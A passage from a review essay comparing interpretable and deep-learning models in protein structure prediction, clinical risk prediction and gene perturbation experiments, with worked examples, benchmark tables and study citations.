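| K | E | K | 16 |
| E | K | K | 4 |
| K | K | E | 4 |
| K | E | E | 4 |
| E | E | K | 4 |
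| K | K | K | 1 |
| E | E | E | 1 |

Positions 1 and 2 have opposite charges in 40 of the 50 sequences, and so do positions 2 and 3, as one would expect if each pair touches. But positions 1 and 3 are also correlated: they have the same charge in 34 sequences, when chance would give 25. A program that ranked pairs by correlation alone could easily report a false contact between them, and in a real protein, chains of true contacts create many false ones.

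The correlation between positions 1 and 3 disappears once position 2 is held fixed. Among the 25 sequences with K at position 2, position 3 is E 80% of the time, whether position 1 is E (16 of 20) or K (4 of 5).

Direct coupling analysis, which Martin Weigt and colleagues introduced in 2009, does this for all positions at once with a Potts model, a tool from statistical physics. *Generative Landscapes and Dynamics to Design Functional Multidomain Artificial Transmembrane Transporters*, which uses the model to design new proteins, gives the formula. The probability that a sequence s belongs to the family is:

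P(s) = (1/Z) exp[ Σᵢ hᵢ(sᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ eᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) ]

The field hᵢ is higher for amino acids that are common at position i. The coupling eᵢⱼ is higher for pairs of amino acids that occur together at positions i and j more often than the rest of the model accounts for. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cocco, Monasson and Weigt (2013) explain in *From Principal Component to Direct Coupling Analysis of Coevolution in Proteins* that the method follows the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing, among all models that reproduce the observed frequencies of single amino acids and of pairs, the one that assumes the least beyond those frequencies.

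K and E are equally common in the toy alignment, so the fields are zero. The couplings for positions 1–2 and 2–3 are 0.69 for opposite charges and −0.69 for like charges, and the coupling for positions 1–3 is zero. The exponential is exp(0.69 + 0.69) = 4 for E-K-E and exp(−0.69 − 0.69) = 0.25 for K-K-K. The ratio is 16 to 1, as in the table.

Calculating Z for a real protein of 100 residues would mean summing over 20¹⁰⁰ sequences, so programs use approximations. One works directly on the correlations. If K is written as +1 and E as −1, the correlation is −0.6 for positions 1–2 and for positions 2–3, and +0.36 for positions 1–3. Since −0.6 × −0.6 = 0.36, the path through position 2 fully accounts for the correlation between positions 1 and 3, and their direct coupling is zero. With hundreds of positions, inverting the matrix of correlations removes all such indirect paths in one step.

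A protein of 200 residues has 19,900 pairs of positions, each with 400 possible combinations of amino acids, which gives about eight million couplings. Nobody could read them all, but each has a plain meaning. A program condenses the couplings for each pair of positions into a single score, and the highest scores form a map of predicted contacts that a biologist can check. The couplings also have some physical meaning. *Benchmarking Inverse Statistical Approaches for Protein Structure and Design* fitted Potts models to simulated proteins whose contact energies were known, and for any given pair of positions the couplings were roughly proportional to those energies.

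Direct coupling analysis also worked well on real proteins. *Fast and Accurate Multivariate Gaussian Modeling of Protein Families* credits it and similar methods with a large rise in the precision of contact prediction, and *Statistical investigations of protein residue direct couplings* (Neuwald and Altschul, 2018) confirmed across thirty superfamilies that the scores match real contacts far better than chance. In 2011 Debora Marks and colleagues used predicted contacts to fold 15 proteins of up to 260 residues, with errors of 2.7 to 4.8 Å over most of each chain. In 2017 Sergey Ovchinnikov, Baker and colleagues combined couplings with Rosetta to model 614 protein families for which no structure was known. The main weakness of the method was that it needed many related sequences, which a large share of proteins did not have.

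### From contact maps to AlphaFold

A map of couplings is a grid of numbers, like an image, and real contacts form patterns in it. Two helices packed side by side, for example, produce a regular series of contacts along a diagonal. A convolutional network can learn these patterns, fill in missing contacts and discard isolated false ones. In 2017 Sheng Wang, Jinbo Xu and colleagues tested such a network on 579 proteins. For each protein, they checked each method's L top-ranked pairs of residues far apart in the sequence, where L is the protein's length. Real contacts made up 21% of these pairs for a leading Potts program and 47% for the network, an opaque model that used the readable Potts model's output as one of its inputs.

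DeepMind entered CASP in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, a system of this type. Its inputs included the parameters of a Potts model. A deep convolutional network predicted a range of likely distances for every pair of residues, and a separate step adjusted the shape of the chain to fit those distances, with a term borrowed from Rosetta to keep atoms from overlapping. An engineer could still look at this hybrid system's distance map to see why a prediction had gone wrong. CASP ranks teams by adding up how many standard deviations each prediction lies above the average. On proteins without a usable relative, AlphaFold's total was 52.8 and the runner-up's was 36.6, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*.

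In this hardest category, the best team's median GDT rose from about 40 in 2016 to just under 60 in 2018 and, with AlphaFold 2, to 87 in 2020. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2's median over all targets that year was 92.4. Its typical error along the backbone was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best team. One assessor remarked that AlphaFold 2's developers had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. The paper came from researchers who had supplied one of the targets, a membrane protein for which they had X-ray data but no structure. AlphaFold 2's model of it, with a GDT of around 80, finally allowed them to work out the structure, which a badly wrong model could not have done.

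The runners-up in 2020 also used neural networks, mostly to predict distances as the first AlphaFold had. The large gap that year was therefore between two generations of deep learning, and interpretable methods had already fallen behind.

### What AlphaFold 2 kept

AlphaFold 2 begins with the same search as a coevolution program. It collects related sequences from several databases, one of which covers 2.2 billion proteins, along with at most a few known structures of related proteins. It uses these to build two tables, one with a row for each related sequence and a column for each position, and the other with an entry for every pair of positions. Each entry in both tables is a list of numbers whose meaning is learned in training.

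A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, then updates both tables. In each block, the network multiplies its numbers for position i by its numbers for position j within each sequence and sums the results over all sequences. With K as +1 and E as −1, the same operation on the toy alignment would give the correlations above, apart from a constant factor. So the network has a built-in way to measure covariation, but it learns what to measure during training. Jumper and colleagues also hid some amino acids in the alignment and trained the network to restore them, so that it would learn to use covariation without a fixed formula for it.

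Another operation updates the entry for a pair of positions from the entries for two other pairs that complete a triangle with it. Triangles are useful here because the distances in any real shape limit one another. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. The designers arranged the calculation so that the network could easily learn this rule, but they did not write the rule into the network.

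The last part, the structure module, converts the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each residue as a rigid body that can move and rotate independently, and it starts with all of them at the same point. Each step shifts and rotates every residue, and the result doesn't depend on the orientation of the whole protein. The chain may break during these steps, which lets the network correct one region without moving the rest. The output then goes back through the whole network several times. Finally, a conventional energy function called Amber is used to correct bond lengths and separate overlapping atoms.

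In ablations, the designers removed or replaced parts of the network and retrained it to see how much each mattered. No single component was essential for the network to do well. It still produced accurate structures with only one of its two kinds of triangle update, though it did better with both. Replacing the full alignment with a table of pairwise frequencies, the same information that a Potts model uses, reduced accuracy relatively little. Accuracy fell most when the designers removed both the structure module's geometric attention and the repeated passes. The physics was dispensable, since the final Amber step made the structures tidier without raising their GDT.

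AlphaFold 2 does depend on the same evolutionary data as coevolution analysis, but it can work with much less. Leaving out either of two large databases of sequences from environmental samples lowered the average GDT by less than one point, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points, and a few proteins lost more than 20. Accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences.

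AlphaFold 2 did away with the explicit score. Rosetta had a term for hydrogen bonds, for example, while AlphaFold 2 forms them correctly without one. Users instead got an estimate of the error at each residue, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy. A biologist who can't follow the calculation can at least see which parts of the result to distrust. Prediction also became faster, taking about a minute for a protein of 384 residues on one graphics processor. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions for free.

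### AlphaFold 3 and the plateau

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It has less built-in knowledge than its predecessor. It relies less on the alignment and replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts with atoms at random positions and removes the randomness step by step, as an image generator does with pixels. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) note in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that the diffusion model let the designers drop the special frames for amino acids and the rules for bonding patterns, and so train on nearly all known structures. On a standard test with drug-like molecules, AlphaFold 3 placed 93% within 2 Å of their true position when given the binding site, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a widely used physics-based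 program.

By 2024, structure prediction for single proteins had little room left to improve. At CASP16 that year, the monomer assessment found that at least one submission had predicted the correct overall fold for every protein, and scores had barely moved since 2022. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, attribute this to the limits of the experiments. The best entry did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, mainly by preparing better sequence alignments.

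Deep learning did less well in other parts of CASP16. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. Complexes of antibodies with their targets were especially hard, probably because an antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history to supply couplings. The team that did best on these combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based docking program, and it still failed on three of eight. For RNA, deep learning was no better than traditional methods, and both did badly without a related structure to copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that far fewer structures are known for RNA than for proteins.

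The organisers designed the 2026 round around these failures. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes a "performance plateau" and makes immune complexes a separate category. Results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, report that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from the structures they produce. The article relies on the team's own account and gives no scores, so it doesn't establish whether the plateau has ended.

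General-purpose AI systems can now also do some of this work. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested coding agents on predicting structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not.

### Altered binding sites

A model that had learned the physics of binding should change its prediction when a binding site is destroyed. Masters and colleagues tested this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in place. They replaced all 11 residues that touch ATP, in three ways, and also ran physical simulations to check whether ATP would stay bound.

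| Change to the 11 residues | Probability of ATP staying bound in simulation | Predictions of the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | ATP in the site |
| All replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid | 0.42 | ATP in the site, in much the same position |
| All replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0.00 | ATP in or near the site, sometimes overlapping the protein |
| Each replaced by a very different amino acid | 0.00 | ATP still in the site |

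The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP often stayed bound in the simulation too. The other two tests are hard to dismiss. Masters and colleagues then repeated the changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Of its high-confidence predictions, 78% put the small molecule in the right place when the site was intact, and 42% to 52% still put it there after the site had been destroyed.

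This is partly because changing 11 residues hardly affects a search for related sequences, so the network receives nearly the same alignment as before. The networks did respond to some changes. When the researchers altered the small molecule instead, giving ATP three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the site.

Other tests suggest that the networks rely heavily on structures they have seen. Some proteins switch between two different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports a test on 92 such proteins with both folds in AlphaFold's training data. Even after some 300,000 attempts, AlphaFold found the alternative fold for only 35% of them. It found one of seven alternative folds that were outside the training data. In some cases AlphaFold 2 predicted a structure that contradicted strong coevolution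 signals in its input, which a Potts model would have shown plainly. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) adds that networks do worse on longer proteins, although the same physics applies, and presents this as a sign that the networks have learned the statistics of their training set.

### Structure without folding

Predicting a protein's final shape is a different task from explaining how the protein reaches it. The leading explanation, energy landscape theory, is an interpretable model. *Sequence co-evolutionary information is a natural partner to minimally-frustrated models* describes evolution as having selected sequences in which the contacts of the final shape mostly support one another. The energy landscape then resembles a funnel, so a chain can reach the final shape from almost any starting point. Simplified simulations based on this idea can estimate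 how fast a protein folds and which parts form first.

AlphaFold 2 was not built to answer such questions. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from it, one for each block in each pass. For one easy protein, the network found the right shape within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the COVID-19 virus, it kept rearranging parts of the structure almost until the end. But these structures are stages of a calculation, and there is no reason to expect a real protein chain to pass through them as it folds.

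Physical simulation therefore remains in use wherever researchers need to calculate motion or energy. At CASP16 the programs were poor at predicting how tightly small molecules bind. Their ranking scores reached only 0.42, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one, and giving teams the experimental structures did not help. The same difficulty in predicting potency has held back neural networks in chemistry. Masters and colleagues recommend checking important predictions with simulations, as they did themselves.

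Drug researchers often use the two approaches in sequence, first taking a protein structure from AlphaFold 2 and then using a docking program with physics-inspired scoring to search for molecules that fit it. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites trials in which such searches found about as many good molecules with predicted structures as with experimental ones.

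### Features inside protein language models

Protein language models do not use the alignment. They learn by predicting hidden amino acids in many millions of sequences. In 2022, researchers at Meta added a structure module to one such model, ESM-2, to create ESMFold, which was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that ESMFold's successor, ESMFold2, produced an open atlas that greatly expands the catalogue of predicted proteins.

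Researchers have made unusually thorough attempts to explain these models post hoc, partly because biologists have already labelled the functional parts of so many proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers and describes each residue with 320 numbers per layer. Even in the best layer, only 46 of the 320 numbers individually matched a known biological concept, and together they covered 15 concepts.

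Simon and Zou then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. This is a second network that rewrites the 320 numbers, x, as a sum of fixed patterns dᵢ:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

There are about 10,000 patterns. Each amount fᵢ is called a feature, and training keeps most features at zero for any one residue. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, and together they covered 143 of the 433 concepts tested, such as binding sites and zinc fingers (small folds held together by a zinc atom). The matches vanished when Simon and Zou scrambled the language model's weights, so the matches reflect what the model learned.

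Simon and Zou used a generous matching rule that counted a domain as found if a feature responded anywhere inside it. One feature responds to just two positions in a type of domain hundreds of residues long, so it finds 1.1% of the domain's residues but 100% of the domains under this rule. That is reasonable for a feature that reliably marks the domain, but it doesn't mean the feature represents the whole domain. Known concepts accounted for fewer than 20% of the features across the layers, and Simon and Zou had a large language model write descriptions of the rest.

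Researchers have since applied the method to far larger models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for ESMC, which has 6 billion weights. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each residue, and its output for 6.8 billion proteins is public. A biologist can look up which features are active in a protein, but that list doesn't explain how the network combines them into a prediction.

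The models seem to have learned something closer to evolutionary statistics than to physics. *AI for Biologists* (2026) notes that a language model can predict which residues touch without any representation of the forces that make a protein fold. In 2024 Zhidian Zhang, Ovchinnikov and colleagues changed each amino acid in a sequence in turn and recorded how ESM-2's predictions shifted at every other position. This gave them a table of couplings between pairs of positions, which had the same form as a Potts model's and could be used in the same way to predict contacts.

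## Clinical risk prediction: readable models that kept pace

Neural networks have gained less ground on medical records than on speech, images or protein sequences. A patient's record is usually a row in a table, with columns such as age, temperature and blood pressure that doctors already know to be relevant, so a network has fewer features left to discover. On some clinical tasks, readable models are about as accurate as any other kind. Where they are less accurate, the best model has usually been an ensemble of decision trees, which is about as hard to read as a network. Since 2025, pretrained networks have led general benchmarks for tables, but their advantage on clinical data is much less clear.

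### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. AUC, the score used in the Tox21 contest, here measures how well a model ranks patients who died above those who survived. On one dataset the best network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second dataset the network's lead was only about 0.02.

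The project also tested a program that learned IF/THEN rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Without that care they would have been in much greater danger, so hospitals relying on a model that had learned this pattern might have sent them home.

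The networks had trained on similar data and had presumably learned the same asthma pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as deleting the asthma column and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the asthma pattern too, they could see the negative weight and change it.

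Accuracy scores could not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same special care as the training patients. A model with the asthma pattern would tend to score better than a corrected one. But if the 0.09 gap on the first dataset was typical, choosing logistic regression would have meant misjudging many patients whom a network ranked correctly. Nobody ran a trial to compare the two kinds of harm.

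### Additive models with pairwise terms

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the second dataset, of 14,199 patients, with a more flexible readable model, the generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. Its formula is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the patient's probability of death, p, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that assigns points to each value of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid that assigns points to each pair of values of two features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no grids.

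The fitting program starts with every curve flat. It takes one feature, say age, and grows a small decision tree that splits patients only by age, choosing the splits that most reduce the model's current errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to the age curve, then does the same for the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. Then it ranks all pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining errors, and keeps however many top-ranked pairs give the best predictions on held-out patients. The pneumonia data had 46 features and so 1,035 possible pairs, and the model used ten of them. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which also gave them error bars for each curve.

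A doctor can follow a prediction by adding up points. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, a risk of 10%. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If asthma subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure) and the other terms cancel out, the total is −1.15, or a risk of 24%. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero, which raises the total to −0.85 and the risk to 30%. The program centres every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so removing one doesn't change their average score.

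The curves also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as apparently protective, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The original project had missed both. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because whoever compiled the records had entered every normal heart rate as zero. The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86, which could reflect retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance.

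Caruana and colleagues also fitted the model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The dataset for this task was much larger, with 195,901 training patients and 3,956 features. The table gives each method's AUC on both tasks.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
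| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA2M beat the random forest on both tasks and roughly tied with boosted trees on readmission. On pneumonia, much of its lead over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves. Medical experts had divided continuous features into ranges for the logistic regression, grouping 65-year-olds with 68-year-olds, for instance, and a GA2M restricted to the same ranges lost about 0.01. The comparison doesn't include a neural network. However, a talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the new model as equal to the best networks of the 1990s on the pneumonia data. Caruana and colleagues did not report a result for the dataset on which the networks had led by 0.09.

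The readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, so it is decomposable but not simulatable by Lipton's definitions. A doctor can still sort the terms by how much each contributes to a single patient's predicted risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal effects, because adding or removing a feature and refitting the model would change the curves of related features.

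### Rudin's argument for high-stakes decisions

Rudin and colleagues argue that decisions with serious consequences call for interpretable models, because people need to find errors like the asthma rule before they do harm, and a post-hoc explanation may misrepresent the model. One of their examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was important, and concluded that race was important in COMPAS too. Rudin and colleagues consider that inference faulty, though they say it remains unclear how much COMPAS depends on race. COMPAS can require more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in them have affected decisions about people's freedom. Yet it appears to be no more accurate than a small decision tree with a couple of variables.

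Their argument also depends on readable models being accurate enough, and here they appeal to the Rashomon set. Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model f, of some chosen type, whose error L(f) is close to that of the best one, f*:

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

If the best model is wrong about 15% of patients and ε is half a percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 15.5%. Breiman's many regression equations with nearly equal errors belonged to such a set. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Lesia Semenova and others showing that a larger set is more likely to include an interpretable model. Large sets are plausible in medicine because a patient's outcome depends partly on things that no record contains, which limits how much any model can outperform the others.

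The argument has limits, some of which Rudin and colleagues state. They see little need for interpretability in advertising, or where a person can easily check the output, such as a program's outline of the heart chambers on a scan. They accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists, and finding one can take a lot of computation. Treating a readable model as an explanation of the disease is also risky, since another model in the set may fit equally well but imply a different explanation.

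Their claim about accuracy is strongest for tables in which each column means something. They say that logistic regression is often hard to beat on such tables after minor preparation of the data. They agree that neural networks have the advantage for pixels and sound, and they recommend networks designed to be interpretable. Most of the interpretable image networks described earlier lost some accuracy, so the case for interpretable models is weaker for an X-ray than for a table of blood tests.

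Reviews of clinical studies partly support the claim about tables. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues found that machine learning and regression were equally accurate in studies with a low risk of bias, though machine learning did better in the others. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a later review of patients who had undergone a procedure to open blocked heart arteries, found machine learning slightly better than traditional risk scores at predicting major bleeding and serious cardiac events. But every study in it had a high risk of bias, and researchers had tested only one of the algorithms on outside data. These reviews don't settle whether readable models are less accurate in general, because clinical tables are a favourable case for Rudin's side of that dispute.

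### Tree ensembles and TabPFN

For most of the past twenty years, the main rivals of readable models on tabular data were random forests and boosted trees. Two comparisons in 2022, one by Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues and one by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Amitai Armon, found that tree ensembles still generally beat deep networks designed for such data. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggested that useless columns hurt the networks' performance and that networks tended to learn functions that were too smooth. They also suggested that ordinary networks readily mix columns together, while trees split on one column at a time, which helps when each column has its own meaning.

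The datasets behind these comparisons had weaknesses. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, checked the datasets of earlier benchmarks for problems such as duplicates, leaked answers and tasks that nobody needs to solve. Only 12 of Grinsztajn's 47 datasets met their criteria, and only one of Shwartz-Ziv and Armon's 11. They then compared models on a new collection of 51 datasets and found that the best deep networks had caught up with boosted trees, provided that researchers combined many tuned versions of each network. On small datasets, pretrained networks did best.

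The best-known pretrained network for tables is TabPFN, which Chupakhin and DiBella used for molecules. Its developers train it on millions of artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect. A user gives it a complete table of past cases with their outcomes, along with the new cases, and it predicts the new outcomes in one pass without adjusting its weights. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) report in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that in 2.8 seconds it outperformed a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. That version handled up to 10,000 rows, and its successor, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), handles up to a million.

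When TabPFN-3 classifies cases, its last step is essentially a weighted average of past outcomes. If only three past patients had any weight, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third had died, the predicted risk of death would be 0.7. In principle, a doctor could look up which patients had the most weight. But the weights come from comparing internal descriptions that nobody can read, a weakness TabPFN-3 shares with the prototype networks for images.

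Other developers have followed, including Google, which announced its model in June in *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026). *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the TabArena leaderboard from the end of October 2026, which had 99 entries. The leaderboard's Elo rating, borrowed from chess, measures how often a method beats the others, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was, on average, than the listed method's.

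| Method | Type | Elo | Gap to the best method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained network | 1,859 | 7.6 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive curves with pairs | 1,254 | 20.6 |
| Random forest | Trees | 1,173 | 22.7 |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8 |

The explainable boosting machine, a later version of the GA2M, still beats random forests, as its predecessor did in 2015. But it would be expected to beat CatBoost on only about 30% of datasets and TabPFN-3.5 on about 3%. The four older methods are scored in their strongest form, which combines several tuned versions and so makes the additive model harder to read. A single tuned explainable boosting machine scores 1,220. On general tables, readable models now trail the leaders by a wide margin, and the linear model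 trails by a very wide one.

### Tests on clinical data

Clinical benchmarks are less favourable to the new networks. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve older methods on twelve tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer had spread or whether a patient would survive for five years. The datasets ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best older method on two tasks and lost on ten, but most of the differences in AUC were no larger than 0.02. It also typically took more than five times as long to run, even with a graphics processor.

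Among the older methods, LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, performed best on six tasks, and other tree ensembles performed best on the remaining six. The study also tested logistic regression and single decision trees, but it didn't include a GA2M, so it doesn't show how close a good readable model would have come.

The design also favoured the older methods. Shaktah and colleagues compared TabPFN with whichever of the twelve did best on the test patients, which gave the older methods twelve chances to score well by luck. They replaced missing numbers with −9, which a tree can easily separate from real measurements but which distorts a linear model. At least one dataset had more than the 50,000 rows that Prior Labs built TabPFN-2.5 to handle (*TabPFN-2.5*, 2025). Newer versions have since appeared. Still, earlier clinical studies give no clear reason to expect a different result. Of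 the 21 that Shaktah and colleagues counted, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured older methods, and in seven the result depended on the task.

TabPFN did somewhat better in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), sharing the top tier with CatBoost on eight datasets from a Chinese hospital. Most other deep networks for tables were unstable, and TabNet had an AUC of 0.35 on one dataset, worse than guessing. Logistic regression nearly matched the best model on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.785 against 0.786, but trailed it on another, with 0.831 against 0.887.

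Dataset size may explain some of the disagreement. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the pretrained network TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a small diabetes dataset, against 0.828 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. XGBoost led on two large intensive-care databases, 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, on emergency and critical care, also found that XGBoost was often the strongest or most stable method, though pretrained networks were rapidly closing the gap. In lending, TabPFN-3 already seems to be ahead. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that it beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

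Doctors also need the predicted probabilities to be right. If a model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the outcome, a property called calibration. A model can rank patients perfectly and still overstate every risk. In Wu's study, TabPFN was among the best calibrated methods, but *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) used a simulation with known true risks and concluded that choosing such a model does not by itself ensure good calibration.

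### The models that hospitals use

Many of the risk models in daily use are far simpler than any of these. Rudin and colleagues describe scoring systems as typical of medicine because people can memorise them. CURB-65, a standard score for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high urea in the blood, rapid breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. British guidelines suggest considering home treatment for patients who score 0 or 1, so the score now helps with a decision for which researchers once trained neural networks. Nurses in English hospitals use a similar score, NEWS2, to detect patients who are getting worse. It adds points for vital signs such as pulse, temperature and breathing rate, and a total of seven or more should prompt an emergency response.

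Hospitals also run models inside their electronic record systems. Paige Nong and colleagues found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, and most of those had models from the company that supplied their record system. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested one widely used example, a sepsis model from the American company Epic that was then a form of logistic regression. Its AUC was 0.63, far below what the company had reported, and it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Although logistic regression is a readable type of model, outsiders could not freely inspect this one because it was proprietary.

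Researchers still often choose logistic regression for new clinical models. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* covers 18 models, and logistic regression was the most common method. Such reviews cover published models, many of which are never used in patient care. Hospitals use deep networks mainly for medical images, and radiology accounts for most of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised.

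## Gene perturbation experiments: large networks against linear baselines

Biologists can use neural networks pretrained on data from millions of cells to study how genes affect one another, but in a 2025 test none of these networks beat a formula that adds up two measured effects. In the experiments, biologists use CRISPR, a molecular tool, to turn one or two genes down or up in a dish of cells. They then measure gene expression, the amount of RNA the cells make from each gene, to see how all the other genes respond. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs. Laboratories can test only a tiny fraction of these pairs, so biologists want to predict the results for the rest.

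A single-cell foundation model first learns from the expression profiles of millions of individual cells, most of them unperturbed, typically by filling in hidden values. *The Landscape of Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Ding, 2026) describes the aim as learning representations of a cell's state that carry over between tissues, conditions and types of measurement. A researcher can then fine-tune the network on some perturbation experiments and use it to predict the results of others. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes another approach, in which the researcher sets one gene's value to zero and sees what the network predicts for the other genes. If the network had learned how genes depend on one another, its predictions could replace experiments that nobody had done.

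### Adding two single effects

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep models. Two were scGPT and scFoundation, foundation models whose developers had claimed they could predict the effects of perturbations. Three other foundation models, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, were built for other purposes, so the researchers added a linear layer to turn their output into expression values. The last two were GEARS, a graph network that uses a catalogue of gene functions, and CPA, which compresses a cell's profile into a short list of numbers and represents a perturbation as a shift in those numbers.

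The first test used an experiment by Thomas Norman and colleagues, who increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in the leukaemia cell line K562. The deep models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

The additive baseline used only the single genes. With expression on a logarithmic scale, its prediction for boosting genes A and B together is:

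ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y_A is the expression measured after boosting A alone, y_B is the same for B, and y₀ is the expression in untreated cells, which would otherwise count twice. Here is an invented example with three other genes in the same cells, where one unit means a doubling:

| Gene | Untreated | A boosted | B boosted | Additive prediction | Measured with both boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
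| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
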